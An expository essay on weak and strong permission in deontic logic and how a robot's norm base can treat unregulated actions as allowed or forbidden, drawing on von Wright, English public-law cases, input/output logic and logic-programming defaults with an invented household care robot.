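# Weak and Strong Permission in Robot Norms: Whether Unregulated Actions Should Be Allowed or Forbidden

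## Permitted, forbidden and unregulated actions

In deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, an action can be permitted in two senses. It is weakly permitted when no norm in force forbids it. It is strongly permitted when a norm in force expressly allows it, or when its permission follows from such norms. Philosophers drew the distinction with lawgivers and citizens in mind, but it also matters for any robot that checks a stored list of rules before it acts. No such list covers everything the robot could do, so its program has to treat the remaining actions as either allowed or forbidden.

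In an invented household, a robot helps an elderly resident. The household has forbidden the robot to tell a visitor about the resident's medical record, to enter an occupied bathroom, and to give medicine without a nurse's instruction. It has expressly permitted the robot to fetch water, to open the door to a named carer, and to tell the resident's husband about prescriptions. Nobody has given the robot a rule about four other actions it can take: moving a chair that blocks the way, unplugging a heater that smells of burning, photographing a visitor, and carrying a knife through a room where a toddler plays. The household would want the robot to move the chair and unplug the heater, but not to photograph the visitor, and certainly not to carry the knife. The robot has only the written rules, which don't include these preferences.

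### Norms and the textbook equivalence

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) defines a norm as a judgment that some behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible, often only in a certain context. In its example, Karli tells an AI agent not to share her medical records, later says that it may tell her husband what prescriptions she takes, and later still says that it must share her health conditions with her children. The invented household's rule about the husband comes from this example. The paper's program stores each statement as a record with a context, a behaviour and an evaluation. For the bathroom rule, the behaviour would be "entering the bathroom", the context "someone is inside" and the evaluation "impermissible". A norm is active whenever the facts of the situation entail its context, so the bathroom rule is inactive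 when the bathroom is empty.

The stored set of obligations, prohibitions and permissions that a robot consults before acting is its norm base. Logicians abbreviate the three kinds of norm with letters: O(a) for "a is obligatory", F(a) for "a is forbidden" and P(a) for "a is permitted". Obligation and prohibition are two ways of putting the same thing. To forbid the robot to enter the bathroom is to oblige it to stay out, and in general

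F(a) = O(not a).

Permission is harder to place. The usual textbook treatment defines it as the absence of a prohibition:

P(a) = not F(a) = not O(not a).

*Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive* attributes part of the definition's appeal to an analogy with necessity and possibility. Something is possible when its opposite is not necessary, and in the same way an action is permitted when leaving it undone is not obligatory. The definition requires only one basic concept, because it defines permission in terms of obligation. It also classifies all ten of the robot's actions, with three forbidden and the other seven, including the photograph and the knife, permitted.

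Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, find the equivalence unsatisfactory because of ordinary cases such as a building site sign that reads "No admittance. Authorised personnel only". The sign permits authorised personnel to enter as an exception to a general prohibition. This permission cannot be merely the absence of a prohibition, because the prohibition is present. The household's rule about the husband similarly makes an exception to the general privacy of the medical record.

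### Von Wright's distinction

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright once accepted the textbook view, but he gave it up in "The Analysis of Norms", the fifth chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963). He argues there that nobody can list all conceivable kinds of act, because new kinds appear as skills and institutions change. (His example is that nobody could get drunk before distilling was discovered. This is wrong, since people already drank beer, but the argument doesn't depend on it.) Any authority that issues norms will therefore always leave many acts whose status it has never considered. For example, if a household robot gets a camera in its second year, it becomes able to photograph visitors, which no rule from the first year covers.

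Von Wright therefore divides acts into those that are subject to a given authority's norms and those that are not, or not yet. Acts in the second group are not forbidden, because the authority has laid down nothing about them. An act is weakly permitted if it is not forbidden, and strongly permitted if it is "not forbidden but subject to norm". Every strongly permitted act is also weakly permitted, but acts in the second group are only weakly permitted.

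Under this definition, a commanded act also counts as strongly permitted, since it is subject to norm and not forbidden. Olson and colleagues carry this over into their program, where an obligation allows a plan the agent already has but never prompts the agent to act. Karli's "you must share my health conditions with my children" therefore works as a permission. Strong permission roughly requires that the authority considered the act and decided to allow it, though von Wright adds that the permission may also follow logically from other norms. A household that lets the robot open the door to a named carer has presumably also let it turn the handle. How far such consequences reach is much less clear, and Governatori and colleagues treat this as one of the complications of the concept.

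The distinction yields three statuses where the textbook equivalence has two:

- **Forbidden**: a norm in force prohibits the action. Entering the occupied bathroom is an example.
- **Strongly permitted**: a norm in force allows the action, directly or by consequence. Fetching water is an example.
- **Unregulated**: the norm base neither forbids nor expressly permits the action in the situation at hand. The chair, the heater, the photograph and the knife all belong here.

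Unregulated actions are only weakly permitted. For von Wright, weak permissions "are not prescriptions or norms at all". They mean only that the lawgiver could not accuse the agent of breaking a rule. If the robot photographs a visitor, it breaks no rule, but nobody has considered or approved the picture. The textbook equivalence hides this by putting the photograph in the same class as the glass of water, which somebody did approve.

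### Two defaults and two maxims

A robot must either act or refrain, so it has to treat an unregulated action as either allowed or forbidden. Olson and colleagues call these two assumptions permissive closure and prohibitive closure. Under permissive closure, the program treats an action as allowed unless it can show that the action is forbidden. Under prohibitive closure, it treats an action as forbidden unless it can show that the action is permitted. The two defaults have the following results in the household.

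| Action | Status in the norm base | Permissive closure | Prohibitive closure | Household's wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three forbidden actions | forbidden | refrain | refrain | refrain |
| The three expressly permitted actions | strongly permitted | may act | may act | may act |
| Moving the chair | unregulated | may act | refrain | act |
| Unplugging the heater | unregulated | may act | refrain | act |
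| Photographing a visitor | unregulated | may act | refrain | refrain |
| Carrying the knife past the toddler | unregulated | may act | refrain | refrain |

Both defaults classify eight of the ten actions correctly, but each misclassifies a different two. The example is designed this way so that counting errors doesn't favour either default.

Permissive closure corresponds to the legal maxim "everything which is not forbidden is allowed", and prohibitive closure to "everything which is not allowed is forbidden". Von Wright discusses the permissive maxim under the related Latin principle *nullum crimen sine lege*, "no crime without a law". On one reading, the principle limits only the authority's right to punish. On another, it permits every act and forbearance that the system does not already forbid. Von Wright insists that this permission is itself a norm, which a legal system may or may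 not contain. It does not follow from the meaning of "permitted". A system that contains it has no gaps, and he calls such a system closed. For a robot, this means that someone has to build in the default, even if the programmer who does so never thinks of it as a rule.

The prohibitive maxim can leave a robot with no permitted option. No norm permits the robot to unplug the heater, and no norm permits it to leave the heater plugged in. If everything not permitted is forbidden, including omissions, the robot must do neither, which is impossible. The permissive maxim avoids this problem because a system can permit both doing something and not doing it without contradiction. Von Wright concludes that the unrestricted prohibitive maxim could work only with a complete inventory of acts, which he thinks nobody can have. A weaker version, which forbids any act whose *doing* is not permitted, is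 coherent, and it implies that not doing such an act is permitted. Robots that check norms only before carrying out a plan in effect use this weaker version, since refraining never has to pass the check. They are therefore always allowed to refrain, even beside a burning heater.

Von Wright later came to think of the two maxims as meta-norms, norms about how to complete a set of norms. In a passage that Žarnić quotes in *Deontic logic as a study of conditions of rationality in norm-related activities*, he says the prohibitive maxim is just as possible logically but "perhaps less reasonable". He also mentions a middle way, in which anyone who wants to do something the code does not permit must first ask the lawgiver. A household robot could also ask first, as long as someone is available to answer.

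His preference for the permissive maxim suits free citizens better than some other agents. English law has long made the default depend on who is acting, and the standard example is a dispute about deer hunting. In August 1993 Somerset County Council banned hunting with hounds on 148 acres of its land because most of its councillors thought the hunt cruel. The Independent's law report *Council hunting ban was unlawful* (1995) records the council's view that every landholder may decide what to allow on the land. A private owner could have banned the hunt because it was cruel. *Is positive authorisation in law necessary for lawful public body action?* (Mortimer, 2012) quotes Mr Justice Laws's High Court judgment, which told citizens "you may do anything you choose which the law does not prohibit" but added that "for public bodies the rule is opposite". The Court of Appeal upheld his decision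 by a majority in *Regina v Somerset County Council Ex Parte Fewings and Others* (1995), where Sir Thomas Bingham held that a local authority may do nothing "save what the law expressly or impliedly authorises". The council had power over the land only for the benefit of its area, and it had not asked whether the ban served that purpose.

The law does not separate private persons from public bodies as neatly as the maxims suggest. In *Malone* (1979), an English case about police wiretaps, the judge held that tapping a telephone could be lawful "simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful". Mortimer shows that appeal courts in England and New Zealand have followed this reasoning for the police and central government, but New Zealand's Chief Justice rejected it in 2011. The House of Lords Constitution Committee, in *The pre-emption of Parliament* (2013), also called it inaccurate to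 describe ministers as free to do whatever a private person may do. Parliament changed the default for English local authorities in the *Localism Act 2011*, which gives them the "power to do anything that individuals generally may do", within limits set elsewhere in the Act. Amendments in 2026 extended this power to more bodies, including combined authorities and national park authorities.

A care robot, like the Somerset council, holds its powers for other people's purposes, which is a reason to consider prohibitive closure for it. But acting on behalf of others does not by itself determine whether actions the rules don't mention should be allowed or forbidden. Parliament moved councils to something close to the citizen's default even though they remained servants of the public.

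### Another meaning of "strong permission"

Some logicians use "strong permission" for a different idea, and the two are easy to confuse. Anglberger, Gratzl and Roy (2015), in *Obligation, Free Choice, and the Logic of Weakest Permissions*, start from the fact that a permission usually concerns a type of action that an agent can carry out in many ways. Suppose the rules permit a passenger to board a plane. This may mean that at least one way of boarding is acceptable, or that every way is. Logicians who work with the second reading, the "open reading", often call it strong permission. It supports the inference

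P(a or b) → P(a) and P(b),

known as free choice permission. If Ann may board by the front or the back door, then she may use the front door and she may use the back door.

Von Wright's distinction depends on whether anybody stated the permission, whereas the open reading depends only on how much the permission covers. Research on artificial agents also uses "strong permission" in the second sense. In *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, a factory has a strong permission when it may take any action that satisfies a given criterion.

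The household example shows why a designer should distinguish von Wright's strong permission from the open reading. Fetching water is strongly permitted in von Wright's sense because someone explicitly permitted it, but not every way of fetching it is acceptable, since one route leads through the occupied bathroom. The open reading would permit that route too, which is a well-known objection to it. Anglberger and colleagues reply that the rules permitted something narrower (fetching water without entering an occupied bathroom) or that the permission has unstated exceptions. Both replies are reasonable for people, who supply the exceptions themselves, but a robot needs someone to supply them. Here "strong permission" always has von Wright's meaning.

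### The designer's choices

The builder of the household's robot first has to decide which permissions to record. Under permissive closure, the robot would fetch water even if nobody had said it may, and some philosophers doubt that explicit permissions are needed as a separate kind of norm. The builder then has to program the default, and a line or two of code can determine whether all unregulated actions are allowed or forbidden. After that, the builder has to handle exceptions and conflicts. For example, a husband who drops in is also a visitor, so the rule about the medical record and the rule about prescriptions may both apply to him.

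A robot allowed to do anything its rules don't forbid will eventually carry a knife past a toddler, while one allowed to do only what its rules permit will leave a heater plugged in because no rule permits unplugging it. Which mistake a household would mind more depends partly on what people intend for actions their rules don't mention, which experiments can help determine. The answer may differ between moving furniture and taking photographs, in which case the robot needs a separate default for each kind of action. The designer still has to check the rules for gaps before the robot encounters them.

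## Whether to record explicit permissions

A robot under prohibitive closure needs recorded permissions, because without them it could do only what some norm obliges it to do. The need is less obvious under permissive closure, since the household's robot would fetch water anyway. If "whatever is not forbidden is permitted," a list of prohibitions seems to settle everything the robot may do.

### What the maxim proves

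The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued against the maxim in *Normative Systems* (1971). They were responding to the jurist Hans Kelsen, who had held that a legal system cannot have gaps because it permits every act it does not forbid. Sucar (2009), in *Regla de clausura y contingencia del derecho*, reconstructs their reply, which starts from an ambiguity in sentences such as "photographing visitors is permitted". A householder who says this to the robot may be granting a permission, while a technician who says it after reading the norm base is only reporting its contents.

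For the householder, "permitted" and "not forbidden" come to the same thing, and Alchourrón and Bulygin accept the textbook equivalence there. Reports are different, because there are two ways to deny one. Let N be the norm base together with everything that follows from it. Someone who denies that N forbids photographs may mean either of these:

N does not contain F(photograph).

N contains not F(photograph), which is the same norm as P(photograph).

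Of the household's norm base, the upper statement is true and the lower one false.

The maxim is itself a report about norm bases, so the word "permitted" in it can mean weak or strong permission:

- **Weak reading**: if N does not contain F(a), then N does not contain F(a).
- **Strong reading**: if N does not contain F(a), then N contains P(a).

The weak reading is a tautology, so it is true of every norm base, even an empty one. The strong reading is false of the household's norm base, which contains neither F(photograph) nor P(photograph). It holds only if the norms happen to cover every action or include the further norm that, for von Wright, closes a system.

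So the maxim cannot fill a gap, which Alchourrón and Bulygin define as a case to which the system attaches no normative solution. On the weak reading, the maxim leaves the case without a solution. On the strong reading, it is true only of systems that have no gaps, so Kelsen could not use it to prove that a system has none without arguing in a circle.

Kelsen later changed his argument, writing that when no general norm obliges the defendant to do what the plaintiff demands, the court applies the law by dismissing the claim. Sucar answers that the duty to dismiss comes from a rule addressed to judges, which a legal system may lack. *Mind the (Legal) Gap* reports Ruiz Manero and Bayón's view that the norms governing judges' decisions are always complete, even where the norms for citizens are not. Spector (2013), in *La clausura interna de los sistemas normativos*, responds to Bulygin's objection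 to Joseph Raz's theory that normative systems are necessarily closed. Bulygin had argued that only strong permissions could close them, and Spector defends Raz's theory.

A robot's control program is complete in roughly the way Ruiz Manero and Bayón describe, because it returns either "go" or "stop" for every plan. But that completeness comes from the program and doesn't fill the gaps in the household's norms.

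### The case against permissive norms

A sceptic can accept all this and still think permissions are useless. If the robot may already act in a gap in its norms, nothing changes when its builder fills the gap with a permission. Atienza and Ruiz Manero quote the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross, who had never heard of a law passed to declare a new kind of conduct permitted, such as listening to the radio. A legislator who sees no reason to interfere keeps quiet. As Hansen and van der Torre describe it in *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms* (2008), David Lewis's 1979 model of permission also needs only weak permission. A master gives a slave orders, which divide the slave's possible actions into prohibited and permitted ones.

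The Polish philosophers Kazimierz Opałek and Jan Woleński went further and argued that permissions are not norms at all. Zirk-Sadowski (2020) reconstructs their argument in *The Normative Permission and Legal Utterances*. If opening the door is strongly permitted, what is the status of leaving it shut?

- If leaving it shut were obligatory, opening it would be forbidden.
- If leaving it shut were forbidden, opening it would be obligatory, and we would know of the permission only through the obligation.
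- If leaving it shut were unregulated, opening it would be unregulated too.

The only remaining possibility is that leaving the door shut is also strongly permitted. A strong permission in the strict sense then marks an act as indifferent, much as having no norm about the act would. Strong permission in a broader sense, which includes obligatory acts, matches weak permission. Either way, commands and prohibitions have already divided up the possible conduct, and the permission adds no further division. Since Opałek and Woleński think norms exist to control behaviour by making such divisions, they conclude that permissions are not norms.

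The step about unregulated omissions is doubtful. The household told the robot that it may open the door to the carer and said nothing about leaving the carer outside, and it is hard to see why not mentioning the omission should cancel the permission. The larger weakness is that the argument covers a norm base at only one moment. At that moment, an expressly indifferent act and an act nobody has mentioned leave the robot equally free, but that can change when somebody adds a norm.

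Opałek and Woleński also concede that lawmakers need permissions in practice. To protect an owner with prohibitions alone, a legislature would have to list every possible way of interfering with the property, so it gives the owner a right to use the property instead. They treat this as a drafting convenience and say that the norms behind the text are still commands and prohibitions. Zirk-Sadowski objects that nobody has proved that such a list could express everything the permission does. For a robot's builder, the concession matters more than the theory, because a norm base is also a drafted text and its writers have the same trouble listing everything.

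### What a stored permission is for

Even Ross accepts that permissions state exceptions, though he would analyse each one as a change to the prohibition it modifies. The household could follow him and store one norm, "do not tell any visitor except the resident's husband about prescriptions". This works well for one exception, but with many, somebody has to find and rewrite the right prohibition each time. People who instruct a robot in conversation don't do that. They say "you may tell my husband" and expect this to override the earlier rule. The Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio, whom Hansen and van der Torre quote, calls permissive norms "subsidiary" because they repeal an earlier command or limit one still in force. A program that stores exceptions separately also needs a way for the permission to override the prohibition, usually by ranking one rule above the other.

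Bulygin found a use for permissions that modify no prohibition. In his 1986 story, a king, Rex, appoints a Minister who may make laws but may not alter Rex's own. Rex permits hunting on Saturdays. The Minister then prohibits hunting for the whole week, but the prohibition has no effect on Saturdays. Rex's permission limited what his subordinate could later forbid, even though nobody had forbidden hunting when he gave it.

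Households have subordinate rule-givers too. Suppose the resident lets the robot open the door to the named carer, and a shift manager at the care agency later tells the robot not to open the door at night. If the builder stored only prohibitions, the program has no record of the resident's permission to weigh against the manager's rule, and the robot won't let in the carer who comes at ten at night. Hansen and van der Torre call a norm weakly redundant if deleting it would change nothing now, and strongly redundant if deleting it would change nothing however people later extended the norm base. The resident's permission may be weakly redundant under permissive closure, but it isn't strongly redundant. Ross overlooks this difference in his radio example, because a law permitting people to listen to the radio would be useful if a town council might ban listening.

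This reply depends on a hierarchy. If the resident alone makes the rules and can withdraw any of them, an earlier permission doesn't bind the resident. It can still be useful, because it lets the program detect the clash and ask the resident which rule they now want.

A stored permission also shows that somebody considered the case. A robot that asks before doing anything its rules don't cover, as in von Wright's middle way, needs a record of what people have already decided, or it will ask every time it fetches a glass of water. After an accident, the household can also check the record to see whether anyone had approved the action.

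### Three definitions from input/output logic

The arguments about later prohibitions and implied permissions become more exact in input/output logic, which Makinson and van der Torre (2003) introduce in *What is Input/Output Logic?*. They don't treat norms as sentences that could be true or false. They write a norm as a pair (a, x), read "if a, then x is obligatory", and collect the obligations and prohibitions in a set G. Logic only prepares the facts before they go into G and unpacks what comes out. In the simplest version,

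out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))),

where A is the set of known facts and Cn(A) is everything that follows logically from them. The inner Cn expands the facts, G returns the x of every norm whose condition is among them, and the outer Cn adds whatever follows from the results. The notation (a, x) ∈ out(G) means that G makes x obligatory when a is the input.

A small part of the care robot's norm base illustrates the definitions. "Always" stands for a condition that holds in every situation, and P is the set of explicit permissions.

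G = {(occupied, not enter), (carer, announce)}

P = {(carer, open), (always, fetch water)}

The robot must not enter an occupied bathroom, and it must tell the resident when the named carer is at the door. It may open the door to the carer, and it may always fetch water.

**Negative permission** is weak permission in this notation:

(a, x) ∈ negperm(G) if and only if (a, not x) ∉ out(G).

An action is negatively permitted in a situation if G yields no obligation to refrain from it. For example, no norm in G applies to the input "a visitor is present", so "not photograph" is not in the output and photographing the visitor is negatively permitted.

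New facts can remove a negative permission. With no information about the bathroom, G yields no prohibition on entering, so entering is negatively permitted. If "occupied" is added to the input, G does yield a prohibition. A robot that doesn't check whether anyone is inside will therefore find no norm against entering. The definition is safe only for a program that gathers the relevant facts before consulting the norms.

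**Static positive permission**, which Makinson and van der Torre's overview calls forward permission, corresponds to strong permission:

(a, x) ∈ statperm(P, G) if and only if (a, x) ∈ out(G ∪ Q), where Q contains one norm from P or none.

The program temporarily treats a single explicit permission as an obligation, adds it to the real obligations and derives what follows. When the carer is at the door, it derives "open" and also "open and announce", because the permission combines with the duty to announce. It can't derive "photograph" from any such combination, so photographing a visitor is negatively but not statically permitted.

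*Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and Van der Torre, 2023) explains why Q may contain only one permission. Alice may be allowed to drink and allowed to drive without being allowed to drink and drive. Likewise, the robot's two permissions don't together allow it to open the door while holding a full glass.

The definition also specifies how far a permission extends, which von Wright left vague. In the simple version, anything that follows logically from a permitted act is permitted. If the norm base defines "open" as turning the handle and pulling, permission to open the door includes permission to turn the handle. Olszewski and colleagues give an example where this inference is dangerous, in which one medicine is safe only in combination with another. Permission to give both would then include permission to give the first alone, which is unsafe. They advise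 against the inference when the parts of a permission belong together, and they study versions of the logic without it. A builder who chooses one of those versions for the medicine cupboard can no longer infer permission to turn the door handle and may have to record it separately.

**Dynamic positive permission** captures the effect that Rex's permission had on the Minister. Makinson and van der Torre define it in a companion paper, "Permission from an Input/Output Perspective" (2003):

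Let G be the set of explicit obligations and P the set of explicit permissions. An action x is dynamically permitted in condition a if and only if adding a prohibition on x in a to G would forbid something that is statically permitted in some consistent condition c. Formally, (a, x) ∈ dynperm(P, G) if and only if (c, not z) ∈ out(G ∪ {(a, not x)}) for some (c, z) ∈ statperm(P, G), where c is consistent.

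We can test whether x is dynamically permitted under condition a by adding a prohibition on x under a to the existing norms. If the enlarged set forbids something that is statically permitted, in a situation that could arise, the existing norms rule out the added prohibition, and x is dynamically permitted.

The shift manager's rule about the door, (night, not open), is such a prohibition. It implies (night and carer, not open), since a rule for all nights also covers nights when the carer comes. But the resident's permission, (carer, open), implies that opening the door is statically permitted when it is night and the carer is there. These conflict, and the carer could well come at night, so the manager cannot make this rule. The manager can still make a narrower one, (night and not carer, not open), which forbids nothing the resident permitted.

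| Action and situation | Negatively permitted | Statically permitted | Dynamically permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the occupied bathroom | no | no | no |
| Photographing a visitor | yes | no | no |
| Opening the door at night, carer not there | yes | no | no |
| Opening the door at night, caller unknown | yes | no | yes |
| Opening the door to the carer | yes | yes | yes |

The row with the unknown caller could mislead a programmer. Opening the door is dynamically permitted there only in the sense that nobody may impose a blanket ban covering all nights. This does not permit the robot to open the door to whoever rings. Dynamic permission is a test for proposed rules, so it should be run in the interface where people enter new norms, not in the check the robot makes before acting.

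The permissive default should stay outside P, the set of recorded permissions. If a builder implemented permissive closure by having the program write a permission into P for every action that G doesn't forbid, each of those permissions would be protected in the same way as the resident's. The household could then never add a rule against photographs, because the rule would clash with a permission that no person had granted.

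None of the three definitions makes an exception to a prohibition, as Hansen and van der Torre point out, although they regard exceptions as the main job of permissions in law. Add to G a rule against telling visitors about prescriptions, and to P the permission to tell the husband. When the husband visits, the static test puts "tell" and "not tell" together. Everything follows from a contradiction, so in the simple version everything becomes statically permitted, including carrying the knife past the toddler. Stolpe's *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010) avoids this by giving permissions priority and cutting back the obligations that clash with them. Olszewski and colleagues instead define an obligation with exceptions, which works if the output operation includes a consistency check that keeps the contradiction from spreading:

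x is obligatory with exceptions under a if and only if (a, x) ∈ out(G) and (a, not x) ∉ statperm(P, G).

The prohibition on telling then lapses for the husband but still holds for other visitors. They add that replacing static permission with negative permission here would achieve nothing. "Not x" fails to be negatively permitted exactly when x is obligatory, so the extra condition would only repeat the one before it. This confirms the point about the building site sign and answers the sceptics well, at least for anyone who wants to store exceptions separately from the prohibitions they modify.

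Logicians still work with all three notions. *Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics* (2024) carries them over to logics other than the classical one.

### "You may use the lift or the stairs"

People who hear this sentence normally take it to permit each route, which is the free choice inference that Anglberger and colleagues discuss. The inference seems harmless, but it doesn't combine with the rule that whatever follows from a permitted act is permitted. "Use the lift" logically implies "use the lift or carry the knife past the toddler". With both rules in force, the robot could reason as follows:

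P(lift) → P(lift or knife) → P(knife).

Any permission at all would then permit everything. A logic has to give up one of the two rules or restrict it.

Static permission in its simple version keeps the rule about consequences but gives up free choice. If P contains only (always, lift or stairs), the static test returns "lift or stairs" but neither "lift" nor "stairs". A robot under prohibitive closure that looks up each route separately would stay on the ground floor. Under permissive closure it could take either, but only because nothing forbids them. Oddly, if the household later forbids the lift, the prohibition combines with the stored disjunction to make the stairs statically permitted. The entry therefore guarantees only that at least one route stays open, which is rarely what the speaker meant.

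When the speaker is offering a choice, the remedy is to store two permissions, (always, lift) and (always, stairs). The rule about using one permission at a time prevents the logic from combining them into a permission to do both. Whether the robot may do both hardly matters for a lift and a staircase, but it matters when a nurse says that the resident may have one painkiller or the other. A robot that checks each action just before doing it would find that it may give the first tablet at noon and the second five minutes later. The robot therefore also has to store a third entry for the nurse's sentence, a prohibition on giving both.

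Sometimes "or" expresses ignorance instead of a choice. A relative who says "it may use the lift or the stairs, I forget which" has permitted neither in particular. Splitting that sentence into two permissions would record one that nobody gave, so the robot should ask someone who knows before it stores anything.

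## Writing the default into the program

When a robot's program finds no norm that covers an action, it must either allow or forbid the action. The usual programming techniques for this come from databases, where drawing a conclusion from a missing entry is mostly harmless.

### From the timetable to "not p"

A traveller who doesn't find a 15:10 train to the coast in the timetable concludes that there is no such train, because the timetable lists the trains that run and omits the rest. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, call this a classic example of why programs need to draw negative conclusions.

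The computer scientist Raymond Reiter named and defined the traveller's inference in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). Under his closed-world assumption, a statement counts as false whenever the stored information provides no proof of it. His example has four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). The database holds four facts: a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If asked who does not teach B, a program that relies only on proofs from these facts returns nobody, because the database contains no negative facts. With the closed-world assumption it returns c and d, as any reader of the list would. Without the assumption, somebody would have to store the eight negative facts as well to get that answer, and in a realistic database the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones.

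Reiter states that the assumption requires "no gaps in our knowledge". If nobody knew whether a teaches C, leaving that pair out of the list would imply that a does not teach C.

Programming languages such as Prolog apply the same idea through negation as failure, written "not p". Suppose a program contains the rule

stay home if not train(15:10).

To apply the rule, the program first tries to prove train(15:10) from the timetable. If it can't, "not train(15:10)" succeeds and the program derives "stay home". If it finds a proof, "not train(15:10)" fails and the rule doesn't apply.

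Negation as failure and the closed-world assumption can give different results, because a search for a proof may never end. Suppose a household's rules permit its robot to clean the study if it may clean the library, and the library if it may clean the study, but never permit either outright. Neither permission can be proved, so both are false under Reiter's assumption. A Prolog program, however, would alternate between the two rules forever without returning an answer. Apt and Bol explain that no general procedure can decide whether a statement is unprovable, which is why the logician Keith Clark based his version of negation as failure on searches that fail after finitely many steps. Because a robot can't wait forever, its program also needs a time limit, and somebody has to choose another default for what it does when time runs out.

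### The two closure rules

Olson and colleagues write each closure as a single rule using negation as failure. With permissible(a) for P(a) and impermissible(a) for F(a), permissive closure is

permissible(a) if not impermissible(a)

and prohibitive closure is

impermissible(a) if not permissible(a).

Suppose the care robot's program contains the permissive rule, and the robot is about to move the chair. The program looks for a proof of impermissible(move chair). It tries the prohibitions about the medical record, the occupied bathroom and the medicine, none of which concerns chairs. The search fails, so "not impermissible(move chair)" succeeds and the rule yields permissible(move chair). The searches for the heater, the photograph and the knife fail for the same reason, so the robot may perform all four actions. The search succeeds for entering the occupied bathroom, so the rule yields no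 permission.

With the prohibitive rule, the program instead searches for a proof of permissible(move chair). It checks the permissions to fetch water, to open the door to the carer and to tell the husband about prescriptions. None matches, so it derives impermissible(move chair), and it does the same for the other three actions. The danger of a knife or a smouldering heater affects neither program's result, because the search only compares actions with the stored norms.

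The two rules differ in which predicate comes after "not". Permissive closure puts "impermissible" there and so treats the list of prohibitions as complete, while prohibitive closure puts "permissible" there and treats the list of permissions as complete. A programmer can make this choice without writing either rule. A program that stores a list of forbidden actions and contains only the line "if the action is not on the list, go" already has permissive closure. Olson and colleagues find such an unstated permissive assumption in a method for planning with norms that Kollingbaum and Norman published in 2004.

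Closing a predicate also means that some of the stored norms have no effect. Reiter proved that in a large class of databases, purely negative statements do not affect closed-world answers. If the household's prohibitions are written as statements that an action is not permissible, they change nothing under prohibitive closure, since the robot would refrain from those actions anyway. They do have an effect when they limit a broader permission, such as a general permission to talk to visitors.

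A missing norm about photographs does not reflect a decision, unlike a train missing from a timetable, which the railway company chose not to run. So permissible(photograph) expresses only the programmer's policy.

The permissive rule can give the wrong answer when a program uses it to search for a permissible action instead of testing a named one. Suppose a program that stores only prohibitions runs the query permissible(X) with X left open. Prolog tries to prove impermissible(X) for any X and succeeds with telling a visitor about the medical record. So "not impermissible(X)" fails, and the answer is that nothing is permissible. Yet if the program tests the chair by name, the answer is yes. Apt and Bol show the same fault with numbers, where most Prolog systems find no positive number although they accept each one when it is tested separately.

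Clark's remedy was to apply "not" only to statements without open variables. The programmer can ensure this by listing the actions:

permissible(a) if action(a) and not impermissible(a).

The list of actions then becomes part of the default. Suppose the robot gets its camera in the second year and nobody adds action(photograph). The program cannot derive permissible(photograph), so a robot that acts only on a derived permission takes no pictures, while one that acts whenever it can't derive a prohibition still takes them.

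### Keeping "unregulated" as a separate status

Under either closure rule, every action is either permitted or forbidden, so the program no longer records which actions nobody has considered. Olson and colleagues' dialogue agent, SocialBot, uses prohibitive closure. If Jan asks what Karli likes and SocialBot has no permission to tell, it replies "Sorry I can't say". It gives the same reply whether Karli has forbidden the disclosure or has never mentioned it.

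A program can distinguish false statements from unknown ones if it has a second kind of negation. *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1991) added one because ordinary logic programs could not deal directly with incomplete information. In the extended programs, "-p" means that p is false, and it holds only if someone has stored it or a rule derives it. "Not p" holds whenever the program fails to prove p. A statement p can therefore be true, false or unknown, and it is unknown when the program can derive neither p nor -p.

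Applied to permission, this gives back the three statuses of the norm base:

- **Strongly permitted**: the program derives permitted(a).
- **Forbidden**: the program derives -permitted(a).
- **Unregulated**: the program derives neither.

Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, uses this arrangement for AOPL, a language for writing the policies of autonomous agents. She calls an action underspecified in a given state if the policy yields neither literal. (Policy languages of this kind can also grade how well an unregulated action complies.) In a robot's program, a rule can pick out such actions directly:

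unregulated(a) if not permitted(a) and not -permitted(a).

A robot that follows von Wright's middle way can use this rule to decide when to ask.

Explicit negation helps only if the programmer applies it to statements about permission, as in AOPL. In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) apply it to p itself, translating "p is permissible" as "not -p", where -p means that p is false. Anything that the program can't rule out then counts as permissible, as in the textbook equivalence. This translation suits the formal puzzles they want to solve, but it doesn't distinguish the glass of water from the photograph.

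Adding a default to a program with three statuses also requires some care. A programmer might try to get prohibitive closure with the rule

-permitted(a) if unregulated(a).

The chair is unregulated as long as the program can't derive -permitted(move chair). But the new rule derives -permitted(move chair) whenever the chair is unregulated, which makes the chair regulated and removes the reason for deriving the prohibition. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2009), in *Answer Set Programming*, show that a program with such a loop may have no consistent set of conclusions. One unregulated chair would then leave the robot without conclusions about water or medicine either. The programmer can avoid the loop by giving the default's result its own name, such as refrain(a) or ask(a), and keeping -permitted(a) for prohibitions that come from people.

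### Both rules in one program

Since each closure rule looks reasonable, a programmer may include both. Prolog then can't answer the question about the chair. To prove that moving it is permissible, Prolog must first try and fail to prove that moving it is impermissible. But that attempt leads back to trying to prove that moving it is permissible, so the search never ends.

Answer set programming, a style of logic programming, gives such a program a meaning by looking for self-supporting sets of conclusions, called answer sets or stable models. Eiter and colleagues describe the test. One guesses a set of conclusions, deletes every rule that has "not p" as a condition for some p in the guess, and removes the remaining "not" conditions, since the guess makes them true. If the rules that are left yield exactly the guessed set, it is stable. For the chair there are four guesses:

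| Guess | What the remaining rules yield | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| permissible only | permissible | yes |
| impermissible only | impermissible | yes |
| both | neither | no |
| neither | both | no |

The chair therefore has two stable outcomes, as do the heater, the photograph and the knife. These outcomes are independent, so the program has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 answer sets. The six actions that the norm base regulates have the same status in all 16.

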